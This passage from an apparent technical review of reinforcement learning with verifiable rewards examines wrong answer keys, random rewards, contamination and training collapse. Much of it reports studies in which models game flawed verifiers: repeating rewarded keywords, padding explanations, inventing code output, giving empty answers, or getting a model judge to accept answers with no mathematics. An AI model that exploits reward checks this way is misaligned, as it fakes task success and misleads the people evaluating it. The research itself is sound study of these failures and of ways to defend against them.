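To make wrong answer keys, Shao and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model for each problem and kept only the problems on which that answer was marked wrong. Training on these keys still produced more than four-fifths of the gain from correct keys.

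Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. After training with any of the flawed rewards, about 90% or more of its solutions included code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without this training.

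Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why wrong keys help. The first is that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound and worth reinforcing. The second is that a wrong key partly acts as a format reward, because a rollout must present a readable final answer to match any key. Training with the format reward alone gained about ten points less than training with wrong keys, so the second hypothesis can explain only part of the effect.

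Random rewards need another explanation, because their advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set margin from its old value, here 20% of that value, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that move it back. On average, random rewards therefore pull the probability back towards its old value. But a token that starts at 85% cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 102%, so clipping only counteracts its falls. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour. Without clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a later analysis, also concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability.

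The results did not carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with wrong or random rewards. Even the Qwen model gained little on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after its training data ended. The flawed rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

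### Memorized answers or existing skill

One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model.

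The researchers also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores. Without it, the untrained model scored about as well on MATH-500 as it did after training with flawed rewards. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 study of the model's internal layers, attributes the gains to the model switching from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

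To rule out memorization, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained on 700 of them at a time. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's performance. Unlike ordinary RLVR, this test gave partial credit for close answers, because the correct answers had so many decimal places that the model almost never matched them exactly. The result supports the claim that learning new problems requires accurate rewards, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answer keys training can tolerate when answers are marked only right or wrong.

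*Mirage or Method?* disputes that contamination is the main cause. It instead emphasizes "model-task alignment", meaning how often a model can already solve a kind of task at least once in several attempts. A model that already has the ability may improve even with a poor reward. The best evidence comes from puzzles about newly defined arithmetic operations, which neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete from partial text. Training on other puzzles with incorrect rewards raised Qwen's score on these puzzles from 27.2% to 60.8% and Llama's from 60.4% to 70.0%. Correct rewards raised the scores to 82.4% and 76.0%.

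Flawed rewards can therefore help without contamination. But alignment does not reliably predict the results either. The researchers also consider both models well aligned with a set of counterfactual reasoning puzzles, yet incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's score on them from 17.2% to 12.8% and Llama's from 86.4% to 83.2%. The two explanations are compatible, since a memorized answer is one kind of existing ability. Under either explanation, a rising benchmark score can hide the harm that wrong answer keys do.

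### Checking the wrong keys

Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answer keys in *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to match equivalent expressions.

They then checked the entire dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong key with that list. GPT-5 then judged the keys that still appeared wrong. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the judge's instructions until a new sample of 100 contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the problems, leaving 12,769 with keys that were almost certainly wrong.

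The original dataset therefore contained about 2,500 problems with correct keys. That could matter a great deal, because Qwen models can learn from very few problems. In one experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from training on eight problems.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up set of wrong keys. On MATH-500, it finished 9.0 points below a model trained on correct keys, compared with 5 points in *Spurious Rewards*. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. One would expect removing correct keys from the wrong set to widen the gap, but Zhu and Kang also used different training settings, which may explain part of the difference between the papers.

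The loss grew gradually with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no share is safe. Even with every key wrong, training improved the model's first attempts, but no more than training with a format reward alone did.

Several measurements suggest that the model was becoming more confident in its existing mistakes. Its training reward was on average 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, since the wrong keys were answers it already preferred. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME with only wrong keys and 1,343 with correct ones. Its accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained with correct keys kept improving until about step 600.

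Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong keys slightly improved the model's first attempts but reduced the range of problems it could solve over repeated attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With more than one attempt, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues found no such loss with random group flips, though they used a different model and programming tasks.

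Random keys did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each key with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, even though they stopped training early. These keys differ from the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, which ignored the rollout's answer. The damage is surprising because a random integer should usually be inactive. A possible explanation is that the few accidental matches supplied nearly all the updates. In a group of 16, a single match has an advantage of +3.87, and the Adam optimizer partly compensates for the small overall gradient. Yang and colleagues avoided accidental matches by using keys that the model would hardly ever produce, and their model still improved.

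### Algorithms that did not help

Zhu and Kang also tested whether a better algorithm could make up for wrong keys. With 50% of keys wrong, they compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO and four other variants:

- TIS corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model, and also discards uniform groups, as DAPO does.
- DAPO leaves more room for probabilities to rise before clipping.
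- SAPO replaces fixed clipping with an adaptive version.
- PGFC adjusts the update for a known rate of reward errors.

None of the methods improved on GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct answer keys. None solved more problems over repeated attempts either.

This is unsurprising given how wrong keys affect rewards. Discarding groups with uniform rewards removes inactive keys from the batch, but active keys produce mixed rewards and stay in. PGFC received the true error rate, but it assumes that errors occur at random. A correction that treats every task alike can't repair a dataset in which J is close to 1 on half the tasks and negative on the other half, because it can't distinguish the two halves.

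The same researchers then tested errors made by people, using their 600 database-query tasks from BIRD, 62% of which they had corrected. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original tasks and on the corrected ones, and tested them on questions whose answers had also been corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks. PGFC didn't consistently help here either, leaving models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected tasks.

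This is the strongest evidence that ordinary annotation errors matter, since it involves large models and real mistakes. It also suggests that such mistakes do less damage than one would expect from their number. One reason may be that the verifier compares the results of queries, not their text, so a correct query can still earn the reward if the faulty reference query returns the same rows.

### Evidence that models tolerate wrong keys

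Rahman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a few months later. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, with up to 2,048 problems per run. To create each wrong key, they sampled 96 answers to the problem from the model and used the most common wrong one.

When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models got worse on those subjects when 50% or more of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

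The researchers found that a model's behaviour when trained with correct keys predicted how well it tolerated wrong ones. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. The combinations that reached the maximum quickly tended to tolerate fewer wrong keys. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong keys as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. Its reasoning also supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did.

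Earlier training could change this. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on solutions with written-out reasoning. The resulting model could improve even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. Tolerance for wrong keys therefore depends on what a model has already learned and is not fixed by its model family.

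### Why the results differ

Both studies made wrong keys from the model's own answers, but their training setups differ in almost every other respect.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mostly models of 1.5B to 3B |
| Problems | 12,769 | 2,048 |
| Steps | About 600 | 496 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
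| Drift penalty | None | Weight of 0.001 |
| Rollouts per group | 16 | 8 |
| Source of wrong keys | Most common answer, if wrong | Most common wrong answer |

The last row may matter most. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were the model's most frequent answers, so nearly every group would contain a match. Rahman and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. On the easier ones, even the most common wrong answer may be rare. If it appears in 3% of rollouts, only 22% of groups of eight contain it, so the key usually rewards no rollouts. On those problems, the correct answer also starts out more likely than the wrong key, as the proof by Yang and colleagues requires.

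Some of the answer keys that Rahman and colleagues treated as wrong may also have been correct. They used a rule-based checker to identify wrong answers in mathematics and science, the kind of tool that had mislabelled correct answers in *Spurious Rewards*. Choosing problems on which the model sometimes matched the original key probably reduced this error but would not have eliminated it.

Differences in training intensity may also help explain the conflicting results. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high and trained for slightly more steps, and their model with wrong keys was already declining after step 200. A run with a lower learning rate and fewer steps might have ended before much of that decline. The other study's small drift penalty could also have kept its models closer to their starting point.

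Dataset size is a less convincing explanation. Rahman and colleagues' models trained on each wrong key about 15 times, which gave them more opportunity to memorize it. But even with 70% wrong keys, about 600 problems still had correct ones. If eight problems can bring out most of a Qwen model's mathematical ability, 600 provide plenty of useful signal.

The model and the subject clearly matter, since Rahman and colleagues varied both within one setup. Their graph problems came from only two generators, so they are the closest thing in either study to a faulty template. With 50% wrong keys, the formula above puts J between 0 and 0.5 within each generator, so the useful signal is weak even if its direction is still right. Qwen's decline at that level fits this calculation, but its lack of experience with graph problems could explain the decline equally well.

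The two studies may not disagree at low error rates. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score on a 500-question test (nearly 2 points at 75% accuracy). The effect is likely real, because their scores fell steadily as the error rate rose, but a loss this small would also fit Rahman and colleagues' description of performance close to that with correct keys.

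## Errors the model can learn to exploit

Some verifier errors reward a behaviour that the model can repeat on many problems, so training can make such an error common even if it is rare at first. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards one wrong answer to one problem.

Suppose a verifier accepts any rollout that contains a certain phrase, and the model uses the phrase in 1% of its rollouts. With 256 rollouts per training step, two or three will contain it on average. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong and only one contains the phrase, that one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update makes the phrase more likely on other problems too. The next batch contains more rollouts with the phrase, which produce more updates of the same kind.

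How much the model comes to use the phrase depends on what else it is learning. Let f be the share of rollouts that contain the phrase and c the share that are correct, and suppose the two are independent. Using the phrase raises a rollout's chance of a reward from c to 1, a gain of 1 − c. Answering correctly raises it from f to 1, a gain of 1 − f. At the start, with c = 0.2 and f = 0.01, the gains are 0.8 and 0.99. If the phrase spreads first and f reaches 0.9, a correct answer adds only 0.1 to the chance of a reward, and accuracy hardly improves. The phrase likewise adds only 0.1 if the model masters the task first and c reaches 0.9.

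An error rate measured before training does not show how much the rate can rise during training. In the example, the false positive rate equals f, so it starts at 1%, and Youden's J starts at 0.99. The same verifier can later accept 90% of wrong answers with no change to its code.

### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this growth. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. Let q be the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. It grows when

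L + q × D² > 0

D measures how much the parameter changes that would make accepted errors more likely differ from those that would make correct answers more likely. L measures a side effect of learning to favour correct answers over rejected ones. It is positive if the same parameter changes also favour accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over accepted errors.

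The second term is never negative and increases with q, so training pushes harder towards wrong rollouts when they make up more of the accepted ones. If L is negative, the errors shrink when q is below −L/D² and grow when it is above. L and D change during training, so a run can cross this threshold in either direction.

In simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on equal numbers of correct answers and accepted errors, and trained it with GRPO against a verifier that checked only part of each answer. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that the feedback loop can occur, but not how often it does in practice, because few real projects would start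 with accepted errors as common as correct answers.

### Injected errors in decimal arithmetic

The most thorough test uses the decimal sums that Egashira and colleagues generated with a library called Reasoning Gym. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. Each problem came up only once, so the models could not memorize wrong verdicts on particular problems. Besides random flips, the researchers injected four kinds of systematic error:

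- **Format:** the verifier rejects correct answers that contain a common marker for displayed formulas. In a second version, it rejects those that lack the marker.
- **Language:** it rejects correct answers written in English.
- **Near miss:** it accepts wrong answers within 10%, or within 100%, of the right one. If the right answer is 79.637, the 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6.
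- **Keyword:** it accepts any output that contains a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

They then tested most of the trained models on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives the models' pass@1 and pass@16 scores as percentages.

| Verifier during training | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
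| Faultless | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Rejects the formula marker | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Rejects answers without the marker | 85.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Format errors mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the format that the verifier rejected, and then learned from correct verdicts. In one version, though, OLMo still finished nine points below the clean run, so "delay" understates the harm in that case.

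Even the language error, which at first made the verifier reject nearly every correct answer, only delayed training. Qwen learned to pass the language check by answering in Chinese, and OLMo also found a way to pass it. A model can recover like this only if it can produce some correct answers that the verifier accepts, so it learns nothing about a subject in which the verifier rejects every answer.

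Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so most groups had equal rewards and provided no training signal. The gain in pass@1 also overstates how much the models learned. Sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly was enough to raise its pass@1 to 53.3%, and OLMo's pass@16 was lower after training than before.

Models rewarded for using the word "Certainly" opened with it and then solved the problem mostly as before. When the rewarded word was "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, a different Qwen model was more accurate when it wrote code, so the harm from rewarding a behaviour depends on how well the model performs when it behaves that way.

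### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. Let t be a trigger, such as a word that earns the reward, and S the set of sampled rollouts that contain it. Let A*(y) be the advantage that rollout y would get from a faultless verifier. Then

C(t) = (1/|S|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the rollouts y in S

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, a faultless verifier would lead to an advantage of +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger are more often correct than the rest.

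To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 rollouts from untrained OLMo and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
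| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the reward is for using a common phrase, many rollouts receive it from the first step, whatever the phrase's effect on accuracy. If the phrase tends to accompany wrong answers, rewarding it makes the model worse, and training collapses. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. If the phrase accompanies correct answers, the model keeps much of its ability, but its accuracy stops improving once nearly every rollout receives the reward.

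A less common phrase has to become more frequent before it affects training. Phrases that accompany correct answers become more frequent as those answers do, and training again plateaus. Phrases that accompany wrong answers become rarer as the model learns the task, so training is nearly normal. A negative conditional advantage is therefore very harmful when the trigger is common but almost harmless when it is rarer.

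The prediction is useful but limited. A phrase that appears in 5% of rollouts still turns up about 13 times per step, so these runs don't show what happens with a trigger that appears once in ten thousand rollouts. Each phrase had a single run of at most 300 steps, and 18 runs stopped early at a time limit. Calculating conditional advantage also requires knowing the trigger in advance, but the dangerous triggers in a real verifier are usually ones nobody has noticed.

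The initial frequency also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that made the other two models collapse had no effect on it. But it did worse than they did when the verifier accepted near misses, collapsing at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. This is probably because it could already get close to the right answer, so it gained little from being rewarded for near misses.

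### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models did worse, especially OLMo.

The likely reason is that a one-sided range rewards the model for aiming at the wrong number. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers are spread evenly within 5 of whatever number it aims at. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, aiming at 100 always earns the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for becoming more accurate. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 earns the reward half the time and aiming at 105 always earns it, so the model learns to overestimate.

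The same reasoning applies to any check with a tolerance, such as a template that rounds its answers. A tolerance centred on the right answer is safer than a narrower tolerance that lies to one side of it, even though the narrower one has a lower nominal error rate.

### Occasional use of a faultless verifier

Longer training does not fix an exploited error, so Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a faultless verifier on some steps. When they used it on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were delayed instead. With the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the faultless verifier on every second step to prevent it.

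In most cases, the models kept using the trigger even when the switching worked, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Nearly every rollout then earned the reward on steps with the flawed verifier, so those steps barely changed the model, and it learned almost entirely from the steps without the flaw. The unwanted behaviour is therefore likely to remain in a model trained with this method.

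Moya and colleagues used outside checks to audit some of the accepted answers, and added an update that made the errors they found less likely. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2% in their small experiment. They also prove that some information from outside the training record is necessary, because the record contains only the model's outputs, the verifier's verdicts and quantities derived from them, and would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct.

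### Model judges and leaky tests

Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and used a small language model to recheck the answers that the checker rejected. When the small model was an off-the-shelf one, Qwen's average score on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

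The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of the answers it accepted that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But around step 450 of training, the reward rose sharply and the true reward, estimated with GPT-4o, began to diverge from it. The model had learned to get the judge to accept answers that contained no mathematics, and training eventually collapsed.

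Greater accuracy on a fixed set of answers had not made the judge safer, because training led the model to produce answers unlike those in the set. With a different kind of judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the estimated true reward. Huang and colleagues also found weaknesses in the off-the-shelf judge when they tested it directly, but the model they trained never exploited them, perhaps because the model was not strong enough.

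Whether a model finds an error may also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs, each with a different random seed, that trained a model on mathematics using rewards from a language model judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned that empty answers earned the reward. The behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. One successful run with such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

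Leaky unit tests had a much milder effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about a hundred per problem. After 400 steps, across five runs with each set, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On problems outside the training set, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

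This feedback loop did not start in the main experiment. Of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests, an average of 14.5% failed the larger set of tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth in this share, though for one of them the data could not rule out a moderate increase. About half of the failing programs in the main experiment were definitely wrong, and many of the others failed because of faults in the larger set of tests.

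A gap in one problem's tests usually lets a wrong program pass on that problem only. Repeating the program on other problems earns no reward, so there may have been no common behaviour for training to reinforce. The wrong programs also varied, and on the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that training rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

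This result is only partly reassuring, because training improved the models by just 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, so there was little improvement for the leaky tests to reduce. A larger model trained on longer tasks might also find a single behaviour that passes many weak test suites.

### What this means for a flawed template or test

The share of flawed tasks is a poor guide to the harm they will do. Two conditions are more informative: whether the model can already produce the behaviour that a flaw rewards, and whether that behaviour will earn the reward again on other tasks. The misreading in the pens template meets both conditions, because it is a natural mistake that earns the reward every time. A gap in a single problem's tests often meets only the first. Earlier fine-tuning on example solutions that contain the behaviour can also teach the model to produce it.

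Sampling from the model before training gives a rough indication of which errors it can learn to exploit. In the leaky-test study, 16 samples per problem predicted fairly well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80), but did not predict any loss of ability.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) also tried to predict the damage. They trained models with about four billion parameters to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. With an exact verifier, the true reward rose from 0.731 to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. With a verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, the models padded their explanations, and the true reward fell to 0.667 and 0.639. Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order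 did little or no harm.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. From these measurements and a short pilot run, they could predict the type of outcome but not its size. The padding error lowered performance by 0.218 in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 when the researchers repeated it with other software and models. The error had almost no effect on one model at first, but lowered its performance by 0.087 after better initial training made it more capable.

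Most of this evidence comes from models with at most seven billion parameters, and from errors that researchers designed to be easy to trigger. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their main experiments with three seeds, and again in shorter runs with OLMo3-32B. But in their experiments the model could exploit the error on every problem, so they did not test whether an exploitable error in a small share of tasks can ruin a whole run.

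A simple calculation suggests that an exploit that works on only a few tasks usually can't spread to the rest. Suppose an empty answer earns the reward on 2% of tasks and fails on the others. A model that always gave empty answers would earn an average reward of 0.02, far less than one that solves 20% of tasks correctly. If the model can recognize the flawed tasks, it may learn to give empty answers there, but training on the other tasks will make it less likely to do so elsewhere.

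One of the arithmetic experiments supports this. When the verifier rewarded only half of the wrong answers that contained "python", both models trained almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely. The comparison is imperfect because the verifier rewarded these answers at random, so the models could not learn when "python" would earn the reward.

Exploitable flaws matter more when the tasks are very hard. If genuine attempts succeed only 1% of the time, a flaw that rewards empty answers on 2% of tasks becomes the larger source of reward, and giving an empty answer is much easier to learn than solving the task. A fault in a checker shared by all tasks is even more dangerous, because the same behaviour then earns the reward on every task.

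## What sudden collapse looks like and how to find its cause

A model that exploits a faulty checker can ruin a training run, but runs can also collapse even when every verdict is correct. The remedy depends on the cause, so correcting answer keys won't fix a run whose problem is its learning rate or software.

### The order of events in the logs

Training software normally logs the training reward, the entropy, the average response length and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient behind each update). Some programs also log the share of groups with uniform rewards. The true reward has to be measured in a separate evaluation, which often runs only every 50 steps, so a fall in it may show up late.

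The most detailed timeline comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to answer questions using a search engine. In their main example, the reward rose during the first 60 steps, but the probability the model gave to correct responses hardly changed. Between steps 60 and 120, this probability slowly fell while the reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradient norm surged and the reward began to fall. The gradient then exploded and training collapsed.

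Entropy in these experiments rose slowly at first, then steeply just before the collapse, when the model began to write random tokens. Response length hardly changed. Apart from the probability of correct responses, the logged metrics showed little sign of a problem until about step 120.

Entropy can also fall before a collapse. In Verma's small-scale runs, it dropped from about 0.4 to below 0.05, the answers within each group became identical, and the spread of rewards within groups fell to zero. These signs typically appeared 30 to 100 steps before the reward collapsed. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but offers this only as a starting point. By contrast, *EFRame* (2025) shows a late GRPO collapse in which the reward fell sharply while both entropy and the gradient norm spiked.

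*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) counts a run as collapsed when its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps and its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, which is 500 tokens for MATH-500. The length condition suits the paper's experiments, which rewarded short answers, but it would miss a model that collapses into long nonsense. The accuracy condition is more widely useful. At 88% accuracy, a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so one low score may be due to chance, but 200 steps of low scores almost certainly aren't.

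### Two programs that disagree about probabilities

Most reinforcement learning systems use one program to sample rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each addition. The two programs therefore give slightly different probabilities to the same token, but the update rule assumes they are equal.

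Most of these differences are tiny. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes responses in which a typical token's probability differed by about 0.001, but one token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and only about 0.01 in the trainer. The trainer was learning from a token that it would almost never have produced itself. Collapses often began with one or a few such tokens.

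The strongest evidence that this mismatch causes collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). It compares vLLM, a widely used sampler, with a purpose-built sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched sampler and the same answer keys, the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534.

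Those runs used a simpler algorithm than GRPO. The mismatch was harder to recognize in a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only after the first decline began, and the usual estimates of how far each update moved the model looked normal for the first 700 steps. A steady gradient norm therefore doesn't rule out a mismatch.

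Compressing the sampler's weights to save memory widens the gap between the two programs' probabilities. When Verma compressed the weights to four bits, 18.6% of the probability ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, beyond which GRPO's clipping can block updates.

A sampler can also fall behind the trainer, because some systems save time by letting it generate many rollouts before it loads new weights. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that tight clipping keeps training stable in this setting but discards much of the signal, while loose clipping lets the model improve quickly at first and then collapse. Before the collapse, the updates had repeatedly lowered the probability of low-scoring responses from the same outdated model.

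### Correct searches inside wrong answers

Deng and colleagues trace their collapses to GRPO applying the same advantage to a whole rollout. In their task, the model writes a search query, reads the results and then answers. If the answer is wrong, even a good query gets a negative advantage. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout. Penalizing those searches also made correct rollouts less likely, because correct rollouts began with similar searches.

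The effect reinforces itself because tokens with low probability under the model produce stronger updates. To measure it, the researchers applied a single GRPO update for each question and measured the likelihood of the correct responses again. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions, although it was meant to make them more likely.

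Adding a penalty for such falls prevented the collapse and raised the average score by 45.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and 37.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, relative to ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that the falling probabilities were part of the cause. It doesn't rule out the sampler mismatch as a cause, which earlier researchers blamed for collapses in similar systems. A penalty that limits how much the model changes could suppress the mismatch too.

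### Loss of variety and too much fine-tuning

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all g rollouts in a group get the same reward, and so produce no update, is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

A group of eight answers has a more than even chance of receiving identical rewards, and so producing no update, when each answer's chance of being rewarded is below 8.3% or above 91.7%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that 28% to 45% of groups produced no update in its experiments. Across 245 training runs, the share of such groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

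This loss of signal stalls training but doesn't make it collapse. Uniform groups can explain why a damaged model fails to recover, but something else has to damage it first. One possible cause is a drift penalty or an entropy bonus. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that the gradient from the reward shrinks as the spread of rewards falls, while the gradient from these extra terms stays about the same. The extra terms therefore dominate when most groups are nearly uniform.

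The researchers call the result "template collapse", meaning that the model's reasoning becomes stereotyped. The term doesn't refer to faulty problem templates. The text may still vary between attempts, so entropy stays normal, but it no longer depends on the task. To detect this, the researchers check which of 64 tasks best predicts a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the task, the correct task ranks first only 1.56% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

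Heavy SFT can make a model's outputs less varied before reinforcement learning begins. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report by the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, found that models with more passes of SFT had lower entropy and collapsed earlier. For a 7B Qwen model, reinforcement learning added 11.0 points after three passes and only 0.1 after nine. But too little SFT was much worse, with a final average of 36.6 after one pass, compared with 54.3 after three and 51.0 after nine. The Ring-lite model itself ended at 53.1 after either seven or nine passes.

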